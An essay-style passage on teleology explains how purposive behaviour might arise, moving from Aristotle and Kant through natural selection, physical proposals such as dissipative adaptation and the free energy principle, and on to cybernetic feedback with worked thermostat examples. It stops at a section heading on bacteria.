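# Teleology and the Origin of Goals: How Purposive Behaviour Arises in Physical and Biological Systems

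## What is a purpose, and why is it hard to fit into science?

Teleology, from the Greek *telos* (end or goal), is the practice of explaining something by the end it serves. The word also refers to the end-directedness that such explanations describe. A typical teleological explanation is that the heart beats in order to move blood, or that bees huddle to keep warm. Explanations in textbook mechanics do not take this form. A stone rolls downhill because of gravity and the slope, and the usual equations for its motion contain forces, masses and positions but no ends. Living things are made of the same kinds of matter as stones, so either talk of ends in biology is only a manner of speaking, or ends somehow arise in matter that has none.

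Biologists still talk about purposes. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Notions in Biology* (1996), most who study the matter think that evolutionary biology, genetics, medicine and psychiatry cannot do without such talk. Learning what something is for can also be a discovery. The metaphysician Matthew Tugby, in *Teleology* (2024), recalls a photograph of a donkey curling its top lip, a pose he had always thought accidental. He later learnt that the movement exposes an organ that senses pheromones in the air.

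### Four cases

A heart pumps blood, a thermostat keeps a room near twenty degrees, a bacterium swims towards sugar, and a woman walks to a shop to buy milk. The word "purpose" applies to all four, but not in the same sense each time.

The heart has a function, meaning that it is for something. A function is different from a goal, which is a state that a system's behaviour tends to bring about or keep, but can fail to reach. A knife in a drawer has a function, because it is for cutting, but it has no goal, because it is not doing anything that tends to bring about a particular state.

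The thermostat has a goal in this sense, since it turns the heating on when the room cools and off when the room warms. Its parts also have functions. Tugby gives the example of the bimetallic strip, whose function is to gauge the temperature. He argues that any part with a function has it because the part contributes to a goal of the system it belongs to. Many philosophers of biology disagree and tie functions to the history of natural selection instead. An engineer chose the thermostat's parts to produce this behaviour, and the owner picked the temperature. Its purpose is therefore extrinsic, meaning that it was given by a maker or user, whereas an intrinsic purpose comes from a thing's own nature or organisation.

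A bacterium moves toward higher concentrations of sugar, and keeps doing so when the source shifts. It seems to have a goal, but nobody designed it or set its target, and there is no good evidence that it thinks about sugar. Apparent goals without a designer or a conscious intention give philosophers the most trouble.

The shopper has an intention, which means that she walks because she has an outcome in mind. This requires representation, an internal state that stands for something else and can be wrong about it. If she believes that the shop is open but it closed at six, her belief is false and her walk is wasted. It is less clear how simple a system can be and still have representations. The thermostat's strip bends with the temperature, so the bend could be said to stand for the temperature. But if the strip bends too far on a hot day, the only obvious standard by which it misrepresents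 the temperature is what the engineer wanted it to do.

Much confusion about purpose comes from treating one of these cases as another. People infer design from function when they conclude that an eye had a designer, and they infer intention from a goal when they conclude that the bacterium wants its sugar.

### Aristotle's final cause

In the *Physics*, Aristotle observes that people do not think they know a thing until they have grasped the "why" of it. He distinguishes four kinds of answer to a why-question and calls each a cause. His word is broader than the modern English "cause" and closer in meaning to "explanatory factor".

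The usual classroom example of Aristotle's four causes is an acorn growing into an oak. The material cause is what the tree is made from, namely the matter of the seed and the water and nutrients it takes up. The formal cause is the organisation that makes the tree an oak rather than a beech. The efficient cause is the source of the change, here the parent tree that produced the acorn. The final cause is what the growth is for, the full-grown oak.

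In living things, the last three causes coincide. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Aristotle on Causality* explains this with Aristotle's repeated slogan that it takes a human being to generate a human being. Likewise, it takes an oak to generate an oak. The mature form is already present in the parent, so it can influence a new tree's growth before it exists in that tree. Every oak eventually dies and rots, but this is not its end in Aristotle's sense, because he held that "not everything that is last claims to be an end", only what is best.

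Aristotle's account of purpose does not require a mind in nature. One of his examples does involve a mind, that of a man who walks for the sake of his health, but when he discussed the casting of a bronze statue, he gave the efficient cause as the art of bronze-casting, not the artisan. The art determines which steps lead to a statue, whatever the artisan believes or desires, and Aristotle applied this model to plants and animals. In Plato's earlier *Timaeus*, by contrast, a divine craftsman builds the world and its creatures as artefacts, whose standard of goodness lies outside them. For Aristotle, an animal or a plant has its own internal principle of change, which a bed or a coat, as such, lacks.

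Aristotle defended final causes against an imagined opponent who compares teeth with rain. Rain falls because vapour cools, and if the corn grows as a result, that is a coincidence. The opponent suggests that front teeth may likewise come up sharp and back teeth broad by material necessity, and that animals whose teeth happen to suit them survive while the others die. Aristotle replied that teeth regularly grow in the way the animal needs, and that coincidence does not explain this regularity. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, this argument is not a proof. It supports final causes as the best explanation of the match between teeth and needs, so its strength depends on how weak the rival explanations are.

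Galen's anatomy, which explained each organ by its use to the whole body, dominated medicine until the seventeenth century. William Harvey then described the circulation of the blood with mechanical comparisons, such as likening the swelling of the arteries to the inflation of a glove, and he never claimed to have found its final cause. Hobbes and Descartes saw his work as a break with teleological explanation, while Robert Boyle saw it as evidence that mechanical and teleological explanations are compatible. Most of the later debate is over whether the two are compatible.

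### Kant's natural purpose

Immanuel Kant took up the problem in 1790, starting from artefacts. He defined a purpose as a thing whose concept causes it to exist, as a watchmaker's idea of a watch brings about the watch. Organisms seemed to him both like and unlike artefacts, and he called them natural purposes.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Kant's Aesthetics and Teleology* sets out Kant's two conditions for a natural purpose. The parts must be possible only through their relation to the whole, and they must produce and maintain one another. A watch meets the first condition, since each wheel is there for the sake of the watch, but it fails the second because no wheel makes or repairs another. A tree meets both conditions. Its trunk and roots support the leaves, which in turn feed the trunk and roots. The tree also builds its own substance out of foreign material and produces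 other trees of its kind. In Kant's phrase, it is "both cause and effect of itself".

In the *Critique of Judgement*, Kant argued that we must judge organisms "as if produced designedly" because of how human beings think. We understand a material whole by building it up from its parts. When a whole appears to determine its parts, we can make sense of that only by supposing that an idea of the whole came first and guided the making. Kant allowed that a different kind of mind, one that grasped wholes before parts, might see how mere mechanism produces an organism. In his terms, treating organisms as if designed is a regulative principle (a rule for conducting inquiry) rather than a constitutive one (a claim about what nature contains).

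Assuming a purpose is useful as a rule for research. An anatomist who finds an unfamiliar organ assumes that it is for something, and this helps her decide where to look for the mechanism. Kant insisted on the search for a mechanism. He argued that invoking a supreme architect adds nothing to our knowledge of nature, because we have no idea how such a being works, and that explaining purposiveness by a purposive cause is circular. Yet he was sure that the search for mechanism would never be complete, and thought it absurd to hope for a Newton who could explain a blade of grass mechanically.

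Philosophers disagree about whether Kant's idea of a natural purpose is coherent. If a purpose is by definition the product of a concept, a natural purpose looks like a designed thing that nobody designed. Saying that it is only "as if" designed helps little without explaining how it resembles a designed thing. The Kant scholar Hannah Ginsborg proposes that the resemblance is normativity, meaning that both can succeed or fail by some standard. On her view, an eye ought to have a certain structure, whether or not anyone planned it. Andrea Gambarotto thinks instead that Kant's notion is incoherent, because Kant never managed to separate purpose from intention.

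Kant's readers also disagree about what self-production contributes. Many think it is what puts organisms beyond mechanical explanation. Ginsborg replies that watches need teleological explanation just as much, so self-production shows only that organisms are natural. If she is right, maintaining itself is not enough to make a thing purposive.

### The universe and the things in it

Kant called the usefulness of grass to cattle outer, or relative, purposiveness. He contrasted it with the inner purposiveness of the grass, whose parts serve the whole plant. Rivers deposit fertile soil that benefits plants, but we can explain the river without mentioning the plants. Usefulness of this kind counts as purposive only when the thing that benefits is alive.

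Outer purposiveness, such as grass being for cattle and cattle for people, suggests that everything may be for something and that nature as a whole may have a purpose. Kant believed that organisms lead us to the idea of nature as a system of purposes, but he denied that experience could ever reveal what the system is for. The Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *design and autonomy* illustrates why with the example that grass might exist to feed cows, or cows to fertilise grass. Kant's own answer, that nature exists for the sake of human beings as moral agents, rested on a priori argument, not observation.

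Whether the universe has a purpose is a separate question from whether things within it have purposes, and neither kind of purpose implies the other. Hearts could be for pumping blood even if the universe had no purpose. Even Aristotle, who used final causes widely, said that a lunar eclipse has none. A naturalistic account of goals therefore doesn't need to settle whether the universe has a purpose, and believing that it has none is no reason to deny that hearts have functions.

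### Natural selection and the missing designer

Before Darwin, design was the leading explanation for why organisms are suited to their needs. William Paley gave the argument its best-known form in 1802, when he wrote that a benevolent Creator had given living things their structures for certain purposes. In 1859 Darwin offered another explanation. Members of a species differ from one another, and offspring tend to inherit their parents' distinctive traits. Individuals with traits that help them survive and reproduce leave more offspring, so those traits become common. Over many generations, small changes of this kind add up to eyes and wings without any foresight.

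This supplies the inheritance missing from the account given by Aristotle's opponent. That account included survival and death, but without inheritance an animal with well-placed teeth was a lucky accident that might or might not be repeated in the next generation. If the survivors pass their teeth on, one would expect the regular match between teeth and their uses.

Whether Darwin removed purpose from biology is disputed. Michael Ghiselin, a biologist and philosopher, credits him with "getting rid of teleology", but Darwin's contemporaries could not agree on whether he had abolished it or revived it. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Darwin continued to use the language of final causes throughout his life. In 1958 the biologist Colin Pittendrigh introduced the adjective "teleonomic" so that his colleagues could describe end-directed systems without invoking Aristotle's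 final causes.

The dispute persists because the designer explained why hearts exist and, through his intention, also determined what they are for and what would count as a bad one. Natural selection clearly explains why hearts exist. But accepting that Darwin was right about evolution doesn't settle whether a history of differential reproduction can also make it true that a heart is *for* pumping, or that a feeble heart is *defective*.

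### Three tests for a natural account of goals

In 1988, the evolutionary biologist Ernst Mayr listed the common objections to teleology: it seems to invoke a special life force, make the future cause the past, conflict with mechanistic explanation, and attribute minds to things that have none. An account of goals that avoids these problems must still address three features of goals.

**The end comes later than the behaviour it is meant to explain.** The shopper picks up her milk at ten past five, so that event cannot have made her walk at five. Tugby thinks that this worry about backwards causation, which may go back to Spinoza, rests on a misunderstanding. A knife has the function of cutting even if it never cuts anything, so its function cannot depend on a future act of cutting. The reply seems right as far as it goes. If the function of the unused knife does not depend on a future event,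 the function of the used one need not either. But an account of purpose must still identify something in the present or the past that explains the behaviour.

**The end may never come about.** Most acorns never become oaks, and a bacterium may die before it reaches the sugar. Aristotle allowed for this when he said that nature proceeds towards its completion "if nothing interferes". A goal therefore can't be defined simply as the state in which a system ends up. Defining it as a relation between the system and some existing object is also a problem, because a prospector can dig for gold where there is none. Tugby favours the idea that things have real, present powers even if they never exercise them, but grants that unexercised functions raise hard questions about what goal-directedness is.

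Purposive behaviour can fail by a standard. A heart that stops has failed, whereas a stone that stops halfway down a hill has not. Healthy and diseased hearts obey the same physical laws, so the standard has to come from somewhere else. An account of purpose should explain where, and it should also separate what a thing is for from what it happens to be good for. Noses support spectacles, but that is not their function. Not everyone agrees that a thing can have a function it is unable to perform. The philosopher Robert Cummins analyses a function as the contribution a part makes to some capacity of the system, and he accepts that a heart with a hole in it lacks the function of circulating enough blood if it cannot do so. His analysis describes well enough what hearts do, but cardiologists usually mean more by "defective" than it allows, since on his view the word means little more than "unusual"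 or "unwelcome".

The shopper appears to pass all three tests, which is a large part of why people appeal to minds when they explain purposes. Her idea of the milk exists before she sets out, whether or not the shop has any, and it determines what would count as a wasted trip. The thermostat can get its standard from the engineer who designed it. The heart and the bacterium have neither an idea of a goal nor a designer, so an account of them has to find something mindless that plays the same role. Even the shopper passes only provisionally. Her idea is a representation, which can be wrong, and to be wrong is already to fail by a standard, so anyone who explains goals by representations still has to say where that standard comes from.

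## Can the laws of physics contain or produce goals?

Everything that pursues a goal is made of matter that obeys physical laws, so physics is the natural place to start looking for a mindless source of goals. Quanta Magazine's *How Life (and Death) Spring From Disorder* (2017) illustrates the difficulty by replacing a falling cannonball with a pigeon. The laws of motion predict the cannonball's path very well but are of little practical use for predicting where the pigeon will go. The pigeon breaks no law, but an observer could predict its path better by knowing what it is after, such as food or its loft.

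### Balls, light and entropy

A ball released inside a bowl loses energy to friction and comes to rest at the bottom. If someone pushes it, it rolls back. Physicists call such a resting state an attractor, meaning a state that a system moves towards from any nearby starting point. The ball reaches the same end from different starts and returns to it after a disturbance, both of which people often take as signs of purpose.

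But suppose the bowl has a small ledge halfway down and the ball settles there. The ledge is an attractor too, and the forces on the ball balance there just as they would at the bottom. An onlooker might say the ball failed to reach the bottom, but it failed only relative to the resting place the onlooker had in mind.

The ball minimises its potential energy, but minimising something can't be what separates things with goals from things without them, because anything that settles down does it. Mathematicians have shown that, under mild conditions, every stable resting state has some quantity, called a Lyapunov function, that falls steadily as the system approaches it. A cup of coffee cooling to room temperature, for example, minimises the difference between its temperature and the room's.

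Light is a more tempting case. A ray that passes from air into water bends at the surface, and its bent path takes less time than the neighbouring paths would. It looks as if the light had compared the routes in advance, like a lifeguard who runs further along the sand to shorten the swim. Mechanics has a similar rule, the principle of least action. For a thrown ball, the action is the kinetic energy minus the potential energy, added up over the whole flight:

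S = ∫ (K − U) dt

The ball's actual path makes S stationary, meaning that a tiny change to the path leaves S almost unchanged. A stationary value need not be the smallest one, so the name "least action" is misleading. Light reflecting off a sharply curved mirror can take a slower route than the neighbouring ones.

The principle is mathematically equivalent to Newton's equations, which fix each step from the present position and velocity without reference to the endpoint. The end of the path only seems to determine the middle because the physicist chooses an endpoint for the calculation. A ray that enters the water at a different angle takes a quick route to a different point, and this is not a failure to reach the first one.

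Entropy grows for statistical reasons, though its growth can look like an aim of the whole universe. Entropy measures how many microscopic arrangements fit a system's large-scale description. Milk spreads through tea because the arrangements in which it is spread out vastly outnumber those in which it sits in one corner. Marsh (2022), in *Thermodynamics and the Origin of Life*, gives Einstein's formula for chance fluctuations in an isolated system at equilibrium, in which a change of entropy ΔS has a probability proportional to exp(ΔS/k), where k is Boltzmann's constant. Since ΔS is negative for a fluctuation, a large fall in entropy, such as the milk briefly gathering in one corner, is extremely improbable, but it would not be a mistake.

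### Why action points to the future

The growth of entropy may explain the direction in time that every goal needs, although it is not itself a goal. The shopper who sets out for milk can affect whether she has milk tonight, but not whether she had it yesterday. The elementary laws of physics do not explain this difference, because they work equally well in both directions of time. In *Agency in Physics*, Rovelli (2020) argues that agency gets its direction from the growth of entropy, because physics has no other source of direction.

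His clearest illustration is in a companion paper, *How causation is rooted into thermodynamics* (Rovelli, 2022). A stone falls into a quiet pond and makes circular waves. If we remove the stone but hold the pond's past fixed, the surface stays flat. If we instead hold its future fixed, waves included, the laws imply that the water had already been moving in exactly the way needed to send rings out from one point, though nothing ever hit it. Mechanics allows this history, but it strikes us as absurd because water left alone settles down, which it does because entropy was lower in the past. That is why we treat the past as given and the waves as the effect. If the stone had carried no more energy than a jostling water molecule, its impact would have left no detectable trace, and the notions of cause and effect would not apply.

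Rovelli's notion of an agent is deliberately minimal. A person pushing a piston can heat a gas by compressing it, and so can wind driving air down a mountainside. For Rovelli, calling either one an agent means leaving its own workings out of the description. Choice then appears as a large-scale history with several possible continuations, even though the microscopic details may determine which one occurs.

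He models this with a hot body and a colder world made up of N parts. Now and then the body touches the world and passes some heat to one part, which stays warmer than the others for a while. The parts were alike before the contact, and afterwards one of them stands out, so the event has produced log₂ N bits of information. Rovelli argues that the information has to come from somewhere, and that the increase in entropy pays for it. For a choice between two parts, this requires

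C(Tₐ − T_w) ≫ kT_w

where C is the body's heat capacity, and Tₐ and T_w are the temperatures of body and world. When the two temperatures are equal, there is no choice to make.

This partly explains why a future end cannot cause the behaviour that leads to it. It does not account for ends themselves, however, because no part of the world is better for the heat than another. Rovelli was not trying to account for them. He allows that a real agent's inner workings may include a system of values, but the flow of heat does not produce one.

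In *A minimalist account of agency in physics*, Barzegar, Margoni and Oriti (2023) object that Rovelli's account makes every interacting system an agent. They propose that an agent must also model its surroundings, in the minimal sense of sorting the information it receives and using the result in later interactions. This definition is narrower, but perhaps only slightly, since they accept that four electrons could qualify and that in principle even one might.

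*Physical grounds for causal perspectivalism* (Milburn and Shrapnel, 2020) gives a stricter definition. A "causal agent" must have sensors, actuators (parts that act on the world), a memory and a learning mechanism, and a low-entropy energy supply must keep it away from equilibrium. Without that supply, noise would swamp its measurements and actions. In the paper's example, a machine fires particles at a small energy barrier. Fast particles cross it and disappear, while slow ones bounce back. The machine receives a reward whenever a particle returns, so it learns to fire slow ones. The physics explains how the machine can learn this and how much energy that takes, but Milburn and Shrapnel chose to reward returning particles.

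### Does driven matter adapt?

A flow of energy can also create order. A thin layer of liquid heated from below may form a regular pattern of rolling cells that carry the heat upwards. The chemist Ilya Prigogine called such patterns dissipative structures, because they last only while energy flows through them and leaves as heat. The physicist Jeremy England goes further and argues that driven matter tends to become suited to whatever is driving it. Scientific American quoted him as saying that the origin of life "should be as unsurprising as rocks rolling downhill".

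England's argument, which he calls dissipative adaptation, starts from a result about individual paths. Suppose a system changes from one arrangement to another and gives off heat Q to surroundings at temperature T. Then, as Marsh sets it out,

probability of the path / probability of its reverse = exp(Q/kT)

A change that gives off heat of 10kT is therefore about 22,000 times as likely as its exact reversal. When a rhythmic force keeps shaking a group of particles, most arrangements absorb little energy, but a few happen to resonate with the force and can absorb enough to cross barriers that thermal motion would rarely clear. They then lose the energy as heat, which makes the step hard to undo. Over many such steps, the particles should drift into arrangements that look tailored to the force. *Statistical Physics of Adaptation* (2014), by England and colleagues, stresses that the argument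 involves neither self-copying nor natural selection.

Two computer simulations followed in 2017, and Quanta Magazine's *First Support for a Physics Theory of Life* (2017) presented them as the first tests of the idea. *Spontaneous Fine-Tuning to Environment in Many-Species Chemical Reaction Networks* (Horowitz and England, 2017) simulated a network of randomly connected chemical reactions. Only rare combinations of concentrations could draw strongly on the energy in the environment, yet in the long run the network tended towards states finely tuned to extremes of that forcing. *Self-Organized Resonance during Search of a Diverse Chemical Space* (Kachman, Owen and England, 2017) simulated shaking a collection of reacting particles at a fixed frequency, and structures emerged that resonated at that frequency. Wired, quoted by MIT News, judged that both results appeared to support England's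 general thesis but that the implications for real life "remain speculative".

The simulations show that such tuning can happen in model chemistry, but neither they nor the theory implies that it must. Marsh reports a referee's point that the equation compares a path only with its own reversal. A path may be far likelier than its reverse and still be much less likely than a different path from the same starting point. He also quotes Kachman and colleagues on a simulated reaction whose end states absorbed less work than the states before them. A wine glass that shatters at a singer's note is an everyday example. It absorbs energy by resonating, changes irreversibly and ends up as shards that no longer ring.

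Later work has weakened the case for a general link between dissipation and organisation. In *Steering Active-Colloid Assembly by Biasing Dissipation* (2026), simulated self-powered particles formed clusters of three by a low-dissipation route and stripes by a high-dissipation one, when nothing biased them towards either. Baiesi and Maes (2017), in *Life efficiency does not always increase with the dissipation rate*, deny that the properties that support life generally improve as entropy production rises. They give examples from molecular motors, daily biological rhythms and sensory adaptation in which dissipating more power worsens performance.

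England had earlier derived a bound on the energy that a self-copying system must dissipate, and physicists usually read it as a universal link between dissipation and a replicator's rates of growth and decay. Kolchinsky (2024), in *Thermodynamic dissipation does not bound replicator growth and decay rates*, argues that no such link can exist. A replicator that falls apart normally turns into waste, not back into the ingredients it grew from, so its growth and its decay are separate processes. This criticism applies to how the replication bound is interpreted and does not affect the argument about driven particles.

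Even if England is right about driven matter, "adapted" in his sense only means tuned to a drive, so a mixture that never comes to resonate with its drive hasn't malfunctioned. Chemistry World's *Does adaptation lead to a molecular Darwinism?*, discussing the work of Horowitz and England, similarly warns against reading a function into fine-tuning after the fact. The result may still matter for biology. *Theory of nonequilibrium free energy transduction by molecular machines* (2019) points out that self-copying systems could take the process further, because the descendants of a well-tuned system would keep receiving energy in the same favourable way. At that stage, though, inheritance would explain much of the adaptation.

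### Information that a system needs to survive

Survival offers a more promising standard of failure. In *Semantic information, autonomous agency, and nonequilibrium statistical physics*, Kolchinsky and Wolpert (2018) use it to define when information is meaningful to a physical system. Ordinary information theory measures only correlation. A rock's temperature carries information about the weather, for example, but the rock doesn't need that information to continue existing. Kolchinsky and Wolpert call information semantic when a system does need it to continue existing, and they define this in four steps.

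They begin with a viability function, a number that measures how well the system is keeping itself in existence at some later time. Their choice is negative entropy,

V = Σ p(x) log p(x)

where p(x) is the probability of finding the system in state x. The thought is that a living thing must stay within a tiny set of arrangements. By one estimate, the ways to arrange the atoms of an *E. coli* bacterium outnumber the ways that make a living one by a factor of about 2 to the power of 46 million. If the system's state is very uncertain, it is almost certainly outside the living set.

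The next step is to scramble the correlations between the system and its environment while leaving everything else unchanged. This means replacing the joint probability p(x, y) of system state x and environment state y with the product p(x)p(y), then letting the same dynamics run. The third step is to subtract the viability after scrambling from the viability with the correlations intact. The difference is the value of the information.

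They apply this to a rock, a hurricane and a bird that hides food. Swapping rocks between fields makes no difference to how soon they crumble. A hurricane needs a constant flow of energy, but moving it to another stretch of warm ocean under cool air does it no harm over the next hour. A bird moved to a random forest cannot find its food stores and is more likely to die within the year. So the information contributes a great deal to the bird's survival and almost nothing to the persistence of the rock or the hurricane.

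Finally, they remove as much of the correlation as they can without changing viability. What remains is the amount of semantic information.

An invented example shows how the steps fit together. It uses the probability of survival in place of negative entropy, an alternative that Kolchinsky and Wolpert mention. Food is equally likely to lie to the left or right of a forager. The forager has an internal state that always matches the correct side, which is 1 bit of information, and it goes to the side the state indicates. It survives with probability 0.9 if it goes towards the food and 0.1 otherwise. Another internal state matches whether a distant pebble is wet or dry, which are equally likely and independent of where the food is. This state carries a second bit, but it has no effect on what the forager does.

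With everything intact, survival is 0.9. If we scramble all the correlations, the forager goes the right way only half the time, and its survival falls to

0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.5

The value of the information is therefore 0.4. Scrambling one bit at a time reveals which of the two is responsible.

| Correlations left intact | Bits kept | Probability of survival |
|---|---|---|
| Food and pebble | 2 | 0.9 |
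| Food only | 1 | 0.9 |
| Pebble only | 1 | 0.5 |
| Neither | 0 | 0.5 |

The forager has 2 bits of information but only 1 bit of semantic information, because it needs only the bit about the food to keep its survival at 0.9.

Now suppose a mutant forager has the same internal states but always goes to the side away from the food. It survives with probability 0.1, and scrambling its information would *raise* this to 0.5, so the information has a value of −0.4. Kolchinsky and Wolpert count such cases as misrepresentation. This is the closest physics has yet come to a standard of failure, because the mutant uses its information in a way that makes it more likely to die.

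The framework also sets a minimum on the work needed to acquire information, about 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules per bit at room temperature. Kolchinsky and Wolpert imagine a hamburger containing a million joules in one of two places, when there is time to visit only one. Knowing which place to visit gains half a million joules on average, more than 10²⁶ times the minimum work needed to acquire that one bit. Physics therefore explains why using information can be beneficial, at least for something that needs energy to keep existing.

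The standard may belong to the person studying the system rather than to the system itself. Kolchinsky and Wolpert criticise rival theories for assigning goals from outside, yet they acknowledge that in their own theory the scientist chooses the viability function. They reply that viability applies to any physical system, that almost any other goal requires the system to stay in existence, and that the function might be derived from the system's dynamics. Such a derivation would best answer the worry, but it is so far only a hope.

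The scientist also chooses the timescale and the boundary between system and environment, and these choices can change whether information has positive or negative value. A worker honeybee that stings a bear usually dies. If the bee is the system, her information about the bear's location therefore has negative value, and her behaviour looks like a malfunction. If the colony is the system, the same information may have positive value, and she is functioning properly. Kolchinsky and Wolpert suggest choosing the boundaries and timescales that maximise semantic information. This gives scientists a rule, but it is not obvious why the largest value should determine whose purposes count.

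The measure also misses goals that have little to do with survival. The shopper's knowledge of which shop is open guides her walk, but scrambling it would hardly change her chances of being alive next year. Using information to stay in existence also falls short of what theories of self-maintaining organisation require, which is that a system's parts produce and sustain one another.

### The free energy principle

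The neuroscientist Karl Friston's free energy principle is the most ambitious attempt to derive something like goals from physics. It concerns any system that persists while remaining distinct from its surroundings. Such a system must have a boundary, called a Markov blanket, through which all influence between inside and outside passes. According to the principle, the inside of the system will behave as if it were estimating the causes of what reaches its boundary and acting to make its estimates come true.

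More exactly, the system behaves as if it minimised a quantity called variational free energy:

F = D[q(η), p(η | s)] − ln p(s)

Here s is the state of the system's senses, η is the state of the outside world, and p is a model of how the two are related. The system's internal states encode an estimate q of the world, and D measures how far that estimate is from the best one available. The last term, −ln p(s), is called surprise and is large when the sensation is improbable under the model. This "free energy" is a statistical quantity, which Milburn and Shrapnel distinguish from thermodynamic free energy.

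Since D is never negative, F is at least as large as the surprise. A system can lower F by improving its estimate, which resembles perception, or by changing what it senses, which resembles action. For example, someone who feels unusually cold may conclude that the window is open, or she may put on a coat. Sensations that are probable under the model play the part of goals, and the formula has no separate term for what she wants.

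Critics object that the principle applies to far too many systems. If the ball in the bowl were a bead small enough for water molecules to jostle, the long-run probability of finding it at a given place would be proportional to exp(−U/kT), where U is its potential energy there. Its surprise is minus the logarithm of that probability, or U/kT plus a constant. The bead therefore reduces its surprise when it drifts downhill, which is success in the theory's terms, but surprise here is just another Lyapunov function. If every system that settles into a regular pattern satisfies the principle, we cannot use it to identify which ones have goals.

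Treating what is probable as what is good also creates a problem. A patient may have had dangerously high blood pressure for thirty years. If the model only records the states her body tends to be in, it predicts high pressure, and treatment would produce surprise. A defender can say that the model should describe a healthy human body instead, but then something other than the free energy principle, perhaps natural selection, has to determine what counts as healthy.

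Friston and his supporters reply that the free energy principle is intentionally broad. They compare it with the principle of least action, which also applies to everything in its domain and which no single experiment could refute. Scientists test particular models built with the free energy principle, such as a model of how a certain animal forages, rather than the principle itself. This is a fair defence of the principle's usefulness, but anyone who accepts it must give up the claim that minimising free energy is enough for having a goal.

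Another reply distinguishes among the systems that the principle covers. In 2018, the philosopher Michael Kirchhoff, together with Friston and others, contrasted organisms that can adapt with pendulum clocks that synchronise through a shared beam. The clocks perform what the group called "mere active inference", because each responds only to what is happening now. An adaptive organism has a model of what its possible actions would lead to, and it chooses among them by the free energy it expects to result. This separates animals from clocks, as it should, but the separation comes entirely from the model of future consequences, and someone who had never heard of free energy could draw the same distinction. It is also unclear when a physical system really contains such a model and when a scientist has merely found one that fits, since an ingenious scientist can describe almost any behaviour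 as the best way of achieving something.

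## How does feedback make a system head for a target?

Engineers have built many machines that head for a target and correct themselves when they stray, and anyone can open one to see which parts are responsible. During the Second World War, the mathematician Norbert Wiener and the engineer Julian Bigelow tried to build a device to predict where an enemy aircraft would be when a shell could reach it. Pickering's *The Birth of Cybernetics* traces a general theory of purpose to this work. Wiener and Bigelow published the theory in a seven-page paper with the physiologist Arturo Rosenblueth.

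### The 1943 paper

In *Behavior, Purpose and Teleology*, Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow (1943) classify behaviour by an object's inputs and outputs, whatever the object is made of. They call behaviour purposeful if an observer can interpret it as directed at a goal, meaning a final condition in which the object reaches a definite correlation in space or time with another object or event. A torpedo with a target-seeking mechanism meets this definition. A roulette wheel does not, because its makers designed it to be random, and neither does a clock, which has a use but whose hands don't move towards any final condition.

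Rosenblueth and colleagues reserve the word "teleological" for purposeful behaviour controlled by negative feedback. A signal from the target shows how far off course the object is, and the object adjusts its next movement to reduce this error. The feedback is negative because it opposes the error, whereas positive feedback, as in some amplifiers, adds to the original signal. A homing torpedo turns because of its current error, so the later collision does not have to cause the turn. Rosenblueth and colleagues thought that teleology had been discredited mainly because people took it to require causes that come after their effects, and that scientists had then rejected the useful idea of purpose along with the backward causes.

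Some feedback also involves prediction. An amoeba follows a source, but a cat runs towards where the mouse will be. Hitting a moving target with a stone takes two predictions, one for the target and one for the stone.

Feedback can make a system overcorrect. A machine chasing a moving light may swing past it, receive a stronger signal from the other side, swing back too far and miss by more each time. Rosenblueth and colleagues saw the same pattern in patients with damage to the cerebellum, a region at the back of the brain. When such a patient lifts a glass of water, the hand swings more and more widely as the glass nears the mouth, and the water spills. They suggested that the cerebellum's main job is to control the feedback in purposeful movement, which gave their philosophical claim about purpose a form that physiologists could test.

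The paper is not entirely consistent, because it states that all purposeful behaviour may be considered to require negative feedback but then includes a class of purposeful behaviour without feedback. This class includes a snake's strike at a frog, which is over too quickly for the snake to correct it by sight. A defender could reply that the snake used signals from the frog to aim before striking, and that the paper requires signals from the goal only "at some time". But if aiming beforehand is enough, a feedback loop is not essential to purposeful behaviour.

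### Persistence and plasticity

The theoretical biologist Gerd Sommerhoff and the philosopher Ernest Nagel instead defined goal-directedness by the pattern of the behaviour, which is marked by plasticity and persistence. Babcock and McShea (2023), in *Resolving teleology's false dilemma*, illustrate both with a bacterium near food. Plasticity means that the bacterium heads for higher concentrations of food from wherever it starts. Persistence means that it returns to a path towards the food if a grain of sand briefly blocks it.

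Sommerhoff's *Analytical Biology* (1950) explains how this differs from luck. Suppose a hunter shoots a flying bird. Where the gun points and where the bird is when the shot arrives both depend on the bird's earlier flight. If the bird had flown differently, a skilled hunter would have aimed differently, and the aim would still have matched the bird's position. A man who fires at random may also hit the bird, but his aim would not have changed with its flight. Sommerhoff called this matching across a range of possible circumstances "directive correlation".

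Nagel described a system whose parts compensate for one another, so that when one variable changes in a way that would end some state, another changes to preserve it. For example, a runner's temperature would rise during exercise if evaporating sweat did not cool her.

### A thermostat in numbers

A feedback loop measures some quantity, compares it with a target and corrects the difference. The simplest thermostats only switch the heating on and off, but the arithmetic is easier for one that can turn it up and down. Let r be the target temperature, y the temperature of the room, and d the temperature the room would have without heating. If the heater adds K degrees for every degree of error, the room settles where

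y = K(r − y) + d

which rearranges to y = (Kr + d)/(1 + K). The number K, called the gain, is the strength of the correction.

With a target of 20 and a gain of 9, the room settles at 18.5 when d is 5. On a colder day, when d is 0, it settles at 18.0. A five-degree drop outdoors therefore lowers the room temperature by only half a degree. This agrees with the general rule in Boyd's engineering lecture notes, *Integral action*, that feedback of this kind divides the effect of a constant disturbance by one plus the gain.

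The room still never reaches 20 degrees. The heater runs only when there is an error, so at exactly 20 it would be off. Raising the gain to 99 brings the room closer, to 19.85 and 19.8, but still not to 20.

A controller can close the gap by adding up past errors, which engineers call integral control. At each step, it raises the heating by some fraction of the current error, so the heating stops changing once the error is zero. Suppose 15 degrees of heating hold the room at 20, and then d drops from 5 to 0. The room falls to 15. If the fraction is a half, the next readings are 17.5, 18.75 and 19.375, and the room gradually returns to 20. The heater then adds 20 degrees instead of 15, and the extra 5 degrees is half the sum of the errors along the way.

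| Type of heating | Room when d = 5 | Room when d = 0 |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed at 15 degrees | 20 | 15 |
| Proportional to the error, K = 9 | 18.5 | 18.0 |
| Adds up past error | 20 | 20 |

A correction that is too strong can drive a system away from its target. If the controller adds two and a half times the error at each step, an error of 5 becomes −7.5 and then 11.25, and the room's temperature swings further and further from its target, like the patient's glass. Boyd describes the same trade-off in integral control, where a weak correction takes a long time to work and an excessive one makes the system oscillate or become unstable.

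### How a bacterium finds its food

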